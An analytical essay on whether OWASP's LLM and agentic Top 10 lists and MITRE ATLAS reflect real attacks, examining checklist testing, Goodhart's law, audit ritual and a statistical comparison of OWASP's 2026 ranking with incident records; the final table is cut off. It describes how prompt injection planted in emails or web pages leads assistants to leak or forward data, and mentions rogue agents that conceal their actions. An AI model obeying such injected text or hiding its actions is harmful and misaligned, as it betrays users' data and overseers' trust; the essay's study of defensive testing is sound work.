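# Do Checklist-Driven Red-Team Taxonomies Track the Attacks That Occur?

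## The lists, their use as checklists, and what it means to track attacks

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Testers of applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots and coding assistants, often start from a taxonomy. A taxonomy is a published set of named vulnerability or attack categories, sometimes ranked. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes security teams using the best-known taxonomy as a "coverage checklist". Checklist testing here means running test cases for each category on a list and reporting results by category.

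Two organisations publish the lists that such a tester is most likely to meet. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains one Top 10 for LLM applications and another for AI agents. MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres in the United States, maintains ATLAS, a much larger catalogue of attacker behaviour.

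A customer who cannot judge a red team's skill can use a list to check that the team at least tried ten well-known things. But this may be compliance theatre, meaning work that satisfies an auditor or customer without lowering the risk it is said to address. Whether a list is a useful check or theatre depends on how it relates to the attacks that occur, and that relation has several parts.

### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

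OWASP released the first edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in 2023, a second in November 2024 under the label 2025, and a third in August 2026. The list is based on expert opinion. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the project, explain in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that practitioners score each candidate risk for importance and that these scores are combined into a ranking. About 29 people answered the 2026 survey, fewer than the "hundreds of AI security experts" whom OWASP (2026) credits with contributing to the document. The 2026 edition was also the first to use incident records in the ranking, giving them a quarter of the weight.

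The table shows the 2026 order beside the 2025 ranks, following Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The one-line meanings condense the definitions in Respan, a testing vendor's guide to the list, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and SC Media.

| 2026 rank | Category | Meaning | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
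| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential or regulated data reaches a channel that nobody authorised | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so a bad output can become a damaging action | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | A third-party model, dataset or add-on is compromised, or is not what its publisher claims | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model during training, tuning or retrieval | 4 |
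| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use lets an attacker run up costs, disrupt the service or clone the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong or misleading output is credible enough to influence a decision or an action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | An outsider extracts instructions or tool descriptions that the application gives the model but hides from users | 7 (as System Prompt Leakage) |
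| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search, which selects the documents a model sees, let an attacker steer results or read other people's data | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

All ten categories carried over from 2025, eight of them in a new position. Unbounded Consumption rose four places, the largest climb, although Invicti says the largest was Excessive Agency, which rose three. Improper Output Handling fell five places.

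Prompt injection has held first place in every edition because language models have no boundary between instructions and data. An ordinary database separates commands from values, so a programmer can stop user input from acting as a command. Respan explains that a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls in one stream of text, and anything in that stream can work as an instruction. An attacker can therefore inject instructions without talking to the model, by planting a sentence in a web page or email that the model later reads.

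Excessive agency concerns how much damage a model can do when it misbehaves, whether an attacker caused the misbehaviour or the model made a mistake. An assistant that only has to read a mailbox may also have permission to send mail, or it may connect to a database under an account that can delete records. These permissions are not attacks, but they increase the damage that can follow.

These two entries show that the list mixes different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is close to something an attacker does. Excessive agency is a design weakness, sensitive information disclosure is an outcome, and misinformation is a failure that often needs no attacker. Supply chain is a route by which problems enter a system. One event can easily fall under several entries. For example, a planted email (prompt injection) might make an over-privileged assistant (excessive agency) forward customer files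 to a stranger (sensitive information disclosure). Two careful people counting events by category may classify this one differently.

The categories have also grown. In 2026 the project put instructions hidden in images and audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under Improper Output Handling. Respan reports that thin new categories would have split up the list for no gain. That choice is fair, but the same ten headings now cover more of what can go wrong than they did two years ago, without any tester having written a new test.

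### The agentic list and MITRE ATLAS

The LLM list treats a model as one component inside an application. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, for models that act by calling tools, keeping memory between sessions and causing effects elsewhere. In their introduction, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the team that produced the list, present its entries as a response to incidents that had already happened. The review board included staff from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

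Some entries describe an attacker hijacking an agent's goal, poisoning its memory, or exploiting the trust that people place in its explanations. Tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and unexpected code execution are ways an agent's powers can get out of control. The supply-chain and inter-agent communication entries name exposed parts of the system. The remaining two, cascading failures and rogue agents, do not require an outside attacker. The rogue-agent entry covers agents that conceal what they are doing or act on their own initiative.

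ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Its top level consists of tactics, the aims an attacker pursues at each stage of an operation. Under each tactic are techniques, the ways of achieving that aim. Unlike a top-ten list, ATLAS neither ranks its entries nor limits their number. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. By November, the counts had reached 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a move to monthly releases and thank sixteen companies for their help, including banks and security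 vendors.

MITRE (2023) says that ATLAS is based on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique by its grade of evidence. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it succeeded in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means that a threat actor used it in a real incident. These labels are useful to testers because a Top 10 heading groups techniques shown only in the laboratory with those that criminals regularly use.

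The three lists share contributors. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE write the agent techniques that entered ATLAS in September 2025. Its co-founder Michael Bargury sat on the review board of OWASP's agentic list and endorsed the 2026 LLM list at its launch. Microsoft staff reviewed the agentic list, and Microsoft contributes to ATLAS. Sharing experts is hard to avoid in a young field and probably improves all three lists, but it makes agreement among them weak evidence that any of them matches what attackers do.

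### How an awareness list becomes a checklist

OWASP's original Top 10, for web applications, dates from 2003. In the 2017 edition, OWASP (2017) wrote that the goal had been "simply to raise awareness amongst developers and managers", but that the list had become the de facto standard for application security. Its later advice on using the list as a standard calls it "the bare minimum and just a starting point" for testing. Among its categories, insecure design is beyond most forms of testing, and an assessor can learn whether a company's security logging works in practice only through interviews and samples of past responses. OWASP discourages any claim to cover the whole list, "because it's simply untrue", and points people who need a testable standard to a longer document, the Application Security Verification Standard.

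Professional testers have drawn the same conclusion. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written from a penetration tester's point of view, notes that the web categories have grown broader and less concrete. Half of them now each cover more than 30 entries in CWE, the standard catalogue of software weakness types. NVISO advises against commissioning a penetration test "according to the Top 10".

That advice concerns the web list. OWASP (2026) describes the LLM list as a "community-driven guide" with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations for developers, architects and security managers. OWASP (2025) describes the agentic list as a "clear starting point" for reducing risk. These descriptions are modest, as suits an awareness document, but the launch post for the agentic list calls it "The Benchmark for Agentic Security" in its title. In the post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues also announce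 an adoption challenge that will offer participants recognition and certification, which gives people some reason to treat the list as something to pass.

Software does much of the conversion. Promptfoo, for example, is a red-teaming tool with open-source tests. It tests with plugins, modules that each generate malicious inputs aimed at one weakness. *Red Team Plugins*, part of its documentation, counts 157 of them. A tester picks plugins by naming them in a configuration file. For Sensitive Information Disclosure, Promptfoo suggests five: a general privacy test, and four that try to extract personal data by asking directly, by social engineering, by reaching into another user's session, and through a connected database. The tester can replace the five names with the shorthand `owasp:llm:02`.

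NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes the three language models used during the run. An attacking model writes a prompt suited to the application, the target model answers it, and a grading model marks the test case as a pass or a fail based on that answer.

If every case passes, the report shows a green mark beside LLM02. This means only that the grading model saw no leak of personal data in the conversations the attacking model wrote. The OWASP category is far wider. According to Respan, the 2026 entry also covers logs, telemetry, the arguments a model passes to its tools, and even the timing of its responses. Promptfoo tells users to write their own plugins if they care about financial data, health records or confidential business information. Its *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* adds that attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, the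 choice of prompts and the choice of judge. Two suppliers can therefore both report a pass on LLM02 after doing quite different amounts of work, and a green mark in a summary leaves out the qualifications given in the documentation.

The categories also pass from test reports into other paperwork. Respan says that OWASP documents appear in procurement questionnaires, audit findings and internal engineering standards, and that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline although they have no legal force. Respan's own product ends each test campaign with a letter grade, which a company can use to block a software release. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* turns the agentic list into a "defense scorecard". In its guidance on data security for health organisations, NHS Digital calls the web Top 10 "a good starting point" and, a couple of sentences later, tells readers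 to work with website developers "to assure compliance" with it. The guidance thus moves from treating the list as a way to raise awareness to treating it as a checklist, possibly without anyone intending it.

The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's risk-management framework. The AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, has a page for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. With these cross-references, a company that already reports against one framework can translate its results into another with little effort and no new testing. However, identifiers can change meaning between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a questionnaire that omits the year may collect answers about the wrong risk.

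There is a good case for using these lists. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy that recommends ATLAS for assessment, has found that without a shared vocabulary teams overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". On that view, a list counters box-ticking because it gives developers, testers and managers the same words for the same dangers and makes omissions easier to spot. A list can also show the limits of a test. Testers who can only interact with a chatbot cannot examine supply chain or data poisoning, which require access to the systems where developers build and train the product, so Respan advises them to report those categories as untested rather than as passed. A team that follows this advice has a useful written record of what it has not tested.

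### Vulnerability, attack, incident and record

Comparing a list with reality requires specifying whether the comparison is with vulnerabilities, attacks, incidents or incident records, which are easily confused. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An attack is an attempt to exploit a system, successful or not. An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised action occurred, with or without an attacker. An incident record is an entry in a database of incidents.

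A case from MITRE's fact sheet on ATLAS shows the difference between a vulnerability, an attack, an incident and a record. Attackers deceived a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, causing losses of more than $77 million. The vulnerability was the flaw that made the deception possible, and it would have existed even if nobody had attacked. The attacks were the attempts to deceive the system, including any that failed and left no trace. The incident was the fraud and its losses. The record is the case study that someone submitted to ATLAS. If nobody had submitted it, a researcher counting ATLAS case studies would have missed the fraud.

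Whether a list covers this very expensive attack also depends on the list's scope. The OWASP LLM list excludes it by design because a face-recognition system is not a language model, while ATLAS can include it because it covers AI systems in general.

A record can also exist without an incident. EchoLeak, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues give as their example of a hijacked agent goal, was a flaw that let hidden instructions make an AI assistant leak data. It has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A CVE entry establishes that a flaw exists, but not that a criminal ever used it. Yet Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* cites EchoLeak, with its CVE number, among the "real 2025 incidents" behind the agentic list. Calling such flaws incidents is common, and it matters here because most of the records that OWASP's project leads weighed against the expert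 vote in 2026 came from vulnerability databases like CVE.

### Coverage, rank agreement and predictive value

With those terms in place, the claim that a list tracks attacks can mean any of three things.

Coverage is the share of real attacks that fit some category on the list. If there were 200 attacks on deployed systems and 180 of them fitted a category, coverage would be 90 per cent. In practice, coverage is hard to measure because nobody sees all the attacks. It is also the easiest of the three to achieve with a list that isn't useful. A list with the single entry "the system did something its owner did not want" would score close to 100 per cent. Broadening a category to include a new kind of attack raises coverage, but it also gives testers less idea of what to try.

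Rank agreement is how closely a list's order of importance matches the order found in data. Statisticians express it with a coefficient that is 1 when the two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. It matters much more to a team that can fix only three items this quarter, starting at the top, than to one that tests and repairs all ten. Poor agreement does not necessarily discredit the list. OWASP's project leads argue that prompt injection leaves few records because companies defend against it so heavily that most attempts fail, a claim known as the defence effect. If they are right, companies that set priorities by recorded incidents would relax the defences that are working.

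Predictive value is how much passing an audit or test lowers the estimated chance of a later breach. In an invented example, attackers breach 100 of 1,000 applications within a year, so an application picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being breached. If 600 of the applications had passed a checklist test and attackers breached 54 of those, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9 per cent, and a customer who paid for the test learned very little. Had attackers breached 12 of the 600, a pass would lower it to 2 per cent, which is much more informative. Finding real numbers requires following tested systems for long enough to see which are breached. Older audit regimes, such as the payment-card industry's, have had decades to produce that evidence, while the LLM list is three years old.

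A list can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It has high coverage but low predictive value when its categories are broad and its tests are narrow. For example, every real injection attack fits under Prompt Injection, but passing a suite that replays fifty familiar phrases does not show that a system will resist a new one. Rank agreement can be excellent while coverage is poor, because the coefficient compares only the categories on the list, so omitting the most common attack does not lower the score.

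Conversely, passing a test could predict fewer breaches even if the test's checklist missed most attacks. This mismatch is the one most likely to make a checklist look better than it is. Companies that pass may be the ones that employ good engineers and install updates promptly, and they would suffer fewer breaches whatever the test contained. An insurer could reasonably use the result to set premiums. But passing would be a sign of good security and not a cause of it, so a company that bought the test to become safer would have no reason to expect fewer breaches as a result.

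## Theory: why a list and an incident record can differ

Many attacks leave no public record. A company that loses data through an AI assistant may never notice the loss, and if it does notice, it may prefer to tell nobody. The number of attacks that reach a public database depends on four quantities:

records = attempts × success rate × detection rate × publication rate

Each rate applies to the attacks that remain after the previous step. The detection rate, for example, is the share of successful attacks that somebody notices, and the publication rate is the share of noticed attacks that end up in a public database.

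### A worked example

In this invented example, attackers try a Type A attack 1,000 times in a year. Two per cent succeed (20), victims notice half of those (10), and a fifth of the noticed attacks become public, which leaves 2 records. Attackers try Type B only 50 times, but 60 per cent succeed (30), victims notice 80 per cent of those (24), and half of the noticed attacks become public, which leaves 12 records.

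Type B has six times as many records as Type A, although attackers attempt Type A twenty times as often. Most of the gap in records comes from reporting. Type B has 30 successful attacks and Type A has 20, but 40 per cent of Type B's successes are recorded, compared with 10 per cent of Type A's.

If companies see the 2 records, decide that Type A is rare and relax their defences so that its success rate rises to 40 per cent, Type A will produce 400 successful attacks and 40 records. OWASP's defence effect rests on this reasoning, and the arithmetic is sound. But a strong defence is only one possible cause of 2 records, as these cases, also invented, show.

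| Explanation of the 2 records | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Published | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| Poor detection | 1,000 | 40% | 2.5% | 20% | 400 |
| Silence | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 1% | 400 |
| Little interest from attackers | 50 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20 |

In the first row, a company should keep its defences. In the second and third, it has a serious problem that does not appear in the incident record. In the last, it could probably spend its money elsewhere.

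Telling these cases apart requires data on each term. Logs of blocked attempts give the number of attempts and the success rate. A company can estimate its detection rate by planting harmless attacks in its own systems and counting how many its staff notice. A researcher could estimate the publication rate by comparing an insurer's private claims files with the public databases. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends similar sources: tests with known error rates, private audit data, and logs of near misses (failures that someone catches before they do damage). Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, but reporting in healthcare AI and content moderation is less standardised.

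The companies that build and run AI systems hold much of this information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse incident reports that developers do not share. New reporting laws may help regulators more than researchers. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents but gives no authority a mandate to publish the reports, and California's law does not require public disclosure either.

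### How databases fill up

The formula simplifies a longer process that Mengesha and colleagues describe as six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must exist and survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. The biases at these stages multiply. If each stage lost half the cases, fewer than 2 in 100 would get through. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on American social media passes easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably leaves no entry.

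A small number of people also shape what an incident record contains. Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database, mainly with news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The database listed 1,460 incidents, while an OECD monitor that uses language models to sort news stories listed 9,218. The counts differ partly because the definitions differ and partly because the monitor splits one incident into several when articles about it appear more than four days apart.

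Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while routine use makes each failure less newsworthy. It gives the number of accounts that an AI company bans for misuse as an example of a figure that depends on detection. That number rises when the company spends more on finding misuse, so it can grow even if misuse does not.

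Some database entries also never passed through the filter. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of 12 full matches for 2025, six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories about many users.

Vulnerability databases, the source of most of the records in OWASP's 2026 exercise, fill up without any attacker. *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), by Steve Christey and Brian Martin, who each maintained such a database, traces the records back to researchers who pick a piece of software and look for the kinds of flaw they know how to find. In August 2008, one researcher with a crude but effective method caused a spike in reports of a single flaw type. Another, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping them private to give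 a new business an advantage. Anyone who read those counts as attack trends would have seen a surge in attacks using the first flaw type and a lull in attacks on industrial control systems, when only the two researchers' behavior had changed.

### Why checklists might fail

Even a list that matched past attacks perfectly might not prevent future ones, because attackers can switch to something that nobody tests. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2009) made this argument about airports in *Beyond Security Theater*. If officials screen shoes and confiscate liquids, he wrote, terrorists can hide solid explosives elsewhere, and the money is wasted unless the officials happened to guess the next plot.

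How much substitution matters depends on how hard it is for attackers to switch. Schneier's terrorists have no preference among targets, so they can easily change plans. Rewording a malicious prompt is even easier. But if an assistant's developers remove its permission to send email, they block every attack that needs to send one, however it is worded. Two companies can therefore respond to the same category on a list and still differ greatly in how exposed they are to substitution.

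Goodhart's law concerns the people being tested. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes four mechanisms for the law from work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and each has a counterpart in checklist testing:

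- Regressional: the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. A buyer who chooses the supplier with the highest pass rate is partly choosing luck.
- Extremal: the correlation breaks down at extreme values. A product that passes 90 per cent of cases may well be safer than one that passes 70, but a product that passes all of them may owe the last few points to tuning on the test itself.
- Causal: raising the measure does not raise the goal, because something else produces both. Good engineers can explain both a pass and a quiet year.
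- Adversarial: someone games the measure, for example a supplier who learns the test phrases and blocks exactly those.

Goodhart's law does not hold everywhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of optimising a measure very hard depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. When very large gaps are not especially rare, further optimisation can damage the goal, which they call the strong version of the law. In the weak version, further optimisation is merely useless. A security team that polishes its test score for no benefit would be an example of the weak version, which would become the strong version if the polishing used money the team needed for repairs. The law is therefore a reason to be careful about attaching high stakes to a test result, but it doesn't show that the result was uninformative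 to begin with.

Sociologists have a different explanation, which doesn't require deliberate gaming. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt accepted rules because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the rules work. Where the rules get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them on paper while employees do what is practical, and managers avoid inspections that might expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Goals also shift towards things that are easy to certify. In one of their examples, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". A software company could likewise report that it tests for all ten risks without saying whether it fixes what it finds.

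Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers can hardly inspect a chatbot's security, so the theory fits AI security rather well. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Employees who keep up appearances often also work hard to make things function, so a decoupled company may be quite secure, though not because of its certificate.

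In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accountancy scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread since the early 1980s from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment, and argued that much of it had become a ritual of verification. In his account, auditors examine an organisation's systems of control more than the work those systems govern, and the organisation rearranges its work to leave evidence that an auditor can examine. Unlike decoupling, which leaves the engineers' work as it was, audit ritual shifts that work towards producing documents. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power models how audit trails sustain themselves and qualifies his earlier argument by allowing that auditing may enhance the value of what it checks.

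Critics often call the result security theatre, Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer, such as photo-ID checks in office lobbies. Compliance theatre is aimed instead at auditors or customers. Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* concedes that theatre can be useful when people are more frightened than the facts justify, but adds that politicians and companies usually use it in place of real security. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, extended the criticism to AI. They objected to presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk, but accepted that companies may use it effectively in private. Their objection would not apply to a limited test whose limits are stated.

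### Why a short list might work

All these arguments assume either an attacker who adapts or a company that pretends. The case for a short list starts from the observation that most attackers are not very ambitious. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) offers an explanation for why most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year despite the many possible attacks: an attack on millions of people has to be profitable on average. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs far more than they are worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, concludes that defending against every possible attack suits high-assurance settings but is "entirely inappropriate" to financially motivated crime against ordinary users.

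Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this idea into mathematics. An attacker pays a large fixed cost to build an exploit, a working method of attack, and a small running cost to keep using it. The number of machines still open to it after time t is

N(t) = N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of target machines, θ is the share with the flaw, and λ is the rate at which owners repair it. Suppose 100,000 machines start with the flaw and owners repair 90 per cent of those remaining every six months. After half a year 10,000 are left, and after a year 1,000. The attacker keeps the old exploit until the income from the remaining machines falls so low that paying for a new one is worthwhile. Most never build their own and take what they need from a shared pool.

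*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) reports that two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported its model's predictions. It also cites earlier findings that the risk to web users came from about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then listed in databases. An exploit lasted about two years before attackers replaced it. By these figures, attackers do switch to new exploits, but slowly, so a defender who closes the popular routes gains a good deal of time.

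The argument has two weak points. It requires the right list, since 100 entries drawn at random from the 50,000 would include, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous hundred. It also assumes that exploits are hard to build. The Symantec data predate language models that can write exploits, and an attack consisting of a few sentences of English was never hard to write, so two years looks very optimistic for prompt injection.

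*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that targeted attackers, unlike mass attackers, spend effort on each victim and so need victims whose high value is visible in advance. A bank should expect such attackers, so a short list drawn from mass attacks offers it much less reassurance.

Some evidence suggests that attackers of AI systems also prefer methods that take little effort. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's red team, reports that basic techniques often work as well as methods that compute an optimal malicious input, and sometimes better. It also cites a study of 100 web pages that may have been built to fool an automated phishing detector, in which the pages' makers had relied on tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. But the team warns that a fixed set of tests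 measures only harms that people have already thought of, so it would be unlikely to accept a list as a substitute for exploration.

A list also helps teams compare their findings, and this use does not depend on what attackers do. Christey and Martin found that one database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives them ten, so the totals cannot be compared. Shared categories partly solve this problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues map their techniques to ATLAS and ATT&CK whenever they can, so that another team can recognise the same attack in a different product. This works only if different teams would put the same flaw in the same category.

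### What each argument predicts

| Argument | What the evidence should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Defence effect | Logs contain many blocked attempts, and success rates are much higher on undefended systems |
| Attacker substitution | After defenders close one route, attacks move to untested routes and total losses barely fall |
| Goodhart's law | Pass rates rise over the years without a matching fall in breaches, and systems do worse on new tests than on published ones |
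| Decoupling | Companies with identical policies and certificates differ widely in practice, and breaches follow the practice |
| Audit ritual | Paperwork and spending grow, and controls that pass on the day of the audit lapse afterwards |
| Short minimum list | A few methods account for most attacks, and companies that block them suffer fewer mass attacks than similar companies that do not, with little change in targeted ones |
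| Shared vocabulary | Independent teams classify the same flaws in the same way |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A list might stop most mass attacks while the certificate based on it becomes a formality, so a single breach rate for all companies and attackers would be weak evidence for any one explanation.

Breach figures also depend on what companies notice. In another invented case, a group of unaudited companies suffers 100 intrusions and notices 30. A similar group passes an audit that requires better logs and defences. It suffers 60 intrusions and notices 80 per cent of them, or 48. The audit has cut intrusions by 40 per cent, but a researcher who counts known breaches finds 60 per cent more of them in the audited group.

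## Statistical comparison: the OWASP ranking against 6,639 records

While OWASP was preparing the 2026 LLM list, project leaders Lambros and Wilson compared the experts' ranking of risks with 6,639 public records. They call the result exploratory and write that it does not represent OWASP's position, although their work produced the incident data that received a quarter of the weight in the list. They measured only rank agreement, not whether passing a test prevents breaches.

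### From 7,714 records to a ranking

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from four public sources. Three are vulnerability databases: CVE, GitHub's advisory database (GHSA), and OSV, which covers open-source software. They searched these for keywords related to AI. The fourth source, AIAAIC, gathers news of harms and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Of the 7,714 records, 6,639 received a usable label: 6,297 vulnerability advisories and 342 harm reports.

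The comparison sorted the records among 20 candidate risks, twice as many as the published list contains. Ten were the existing categories. Six were new candidates, such as persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants something in an agent's stored memory that affects later sessions. The other four were narrower risks that the project had decided to fold into a broader existing category.

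Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, sorted the records. Each read the text of a record and chose one of the 20 risks, or "out of scope" if none fitted. The study calls the three votes together its classifier.

To measure the classifier's accuracy, one of the project's own leaders judged 1,200 records by hand. The reviewer first labelled each record from its text alone, then looked at the three models' votes and made a final decision. These decisions became the answer key. A further check covered 323 of the classifier's labels.

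The answer key gives precision and recall for each category. Precision is the share of records with a given label that belong in the category, and recall is the share of records belonging in the category that received the label. Precision was 93 per cent for Prompt Injection and for Supply Chain, 31 per cent for Hidden Context Exposure, and 13 per cent for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, where the records the models labelled were mostly cases of data poisoning. The models also confused Hidden Context Exposure with Prompt Injection, since an attacker often extracts an application's hidden instructions to write a better injection. The 33 per cent figure for a kind of fine-tuning attack is close to meaningless because it rests on a single checked record, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 3 to 78 per cent.

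### Correcting the counts

A category with low precision looks busier than it is, and a category with low recall looks quieter. The basic correction for both is

estimated true cases = labels × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the classifier labels 100 records as Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. At 13 per cent precision, about 13 of those labels are correct. If recall is 50 per cent, those 13 are half of the true cases, so the estimated total is 26. If recall is only 5 per cent, the estimated total is 260. The estimated total exceeds 100 only when recall is lower than precision.

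Lambros and Wilson get the direction of the correction wrong in one passage. They write that categories with low precision receive "large upward corrections" because much of their count is misclassification noise, but such noise is a reason to lower a count, which should be raised only to account for missed cases. They have the direction right a page later, where they compare the method to subtracting two pounds from a bathroom scale that reads heavy and describe a "moderate downward nudge" for categories with precision above 50 per cent. The error may be confined to the wording, and it would affect the ranking only if the code contained it too.

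Because precision and recall are uncertain, the full calculation extends the formula by drawing 16,000 samples of plausible values for them. It ranks the categories in each sample, then reports each category's median rank and 90 per cent interval. Most of the intervals cover ten or more of the 20 positions, but the interval for Sensitive Information Disclosure runs only from about first to sixth.

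The correction is much less reliable for the 342 harm reports. All 323 extra label checks were of advisories, so nobody measured precision for the harm reports, and the model assumes that any value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody measured recall on harm reports either, and the model assumes a value averaging about 1 per cent.

At 50 per cent precision, 100 harm reports labelled as one of those 16 categories include 50 correct ones, and dividing 50 by the assumed recall of 0.01 gives an estimate of 5,000 true cases. By the same calculation, 100 advisories in a category with 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall become about 113. The 1 per cent assumption does widen the intervals, but it also lets a few dozen news stories outweigh hundreds of advisories. Although Lambros and Wilson call it conservative, most readers would not use the word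 that way. The multiplier is also very unstable, because 90 per cent of the assumed recall values lie between about 0.05 and 3 per cent, a nearly sixtyfold range.

Misinformation ranked second after correction, partly because of harm reports. If it is among the 16 categories whose recall the reviewer could not measure, its rank may come largely from an assumed number. The problem is smaller if it is one of the four with measurable recall, but its precision on harm reports is still a guess.

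### Weak agreement and five large mismatches

To compare the ranking from the survey of about 29 practitioners with the ranking from the records, Lambros and Wilson used Cohen's weighted kappa, which measures how much better two classifications agree than chance alone would make them. The weighted version treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a distant one:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

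In an invented example, two judges each sort six risks into a top, middle and bottom pair. They place three risks in the same pair, two one step apart, and one two steps apart. The distances total 4 steps, or 0.67 per risk. Random sorting would average 0.89 per risk, so kappa is 1 − 0.67/0.89, or 0.25. Kappa is 1 when the judges sort identically, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

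Agreement between the experts and the records was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The study's summary calls this weak agreement, which is a fair description of the central estimate, but the interval runs from slight disagreement to what statisticians conventionally call moderate agreement. With so few categories and such uncertain ranks, the study had little chance of producing a clear answer either way.

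The kappa calculation also excludes three of the 20 risks: Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Unbounded Consumption. Nearly all their records came from one kind of source, so the model could not cross-check them. All three are on the published list, so the comparison covers only seven of the ten categories that testers use.

Five risks showed the largest gaps. The ranks are out of 20, with intervals in brackets.

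| Candidate risk | Experts | Records | Explanation given in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | Companies defend against it, so fewer successful exploits become public |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | The harm database holds many deepfake and disinformation stories, and the category overlaps with others |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | The threat is too new to have left many records |
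| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation (attacks through a common standard for connecting models to tools) | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | The threat is too new to have left many records |
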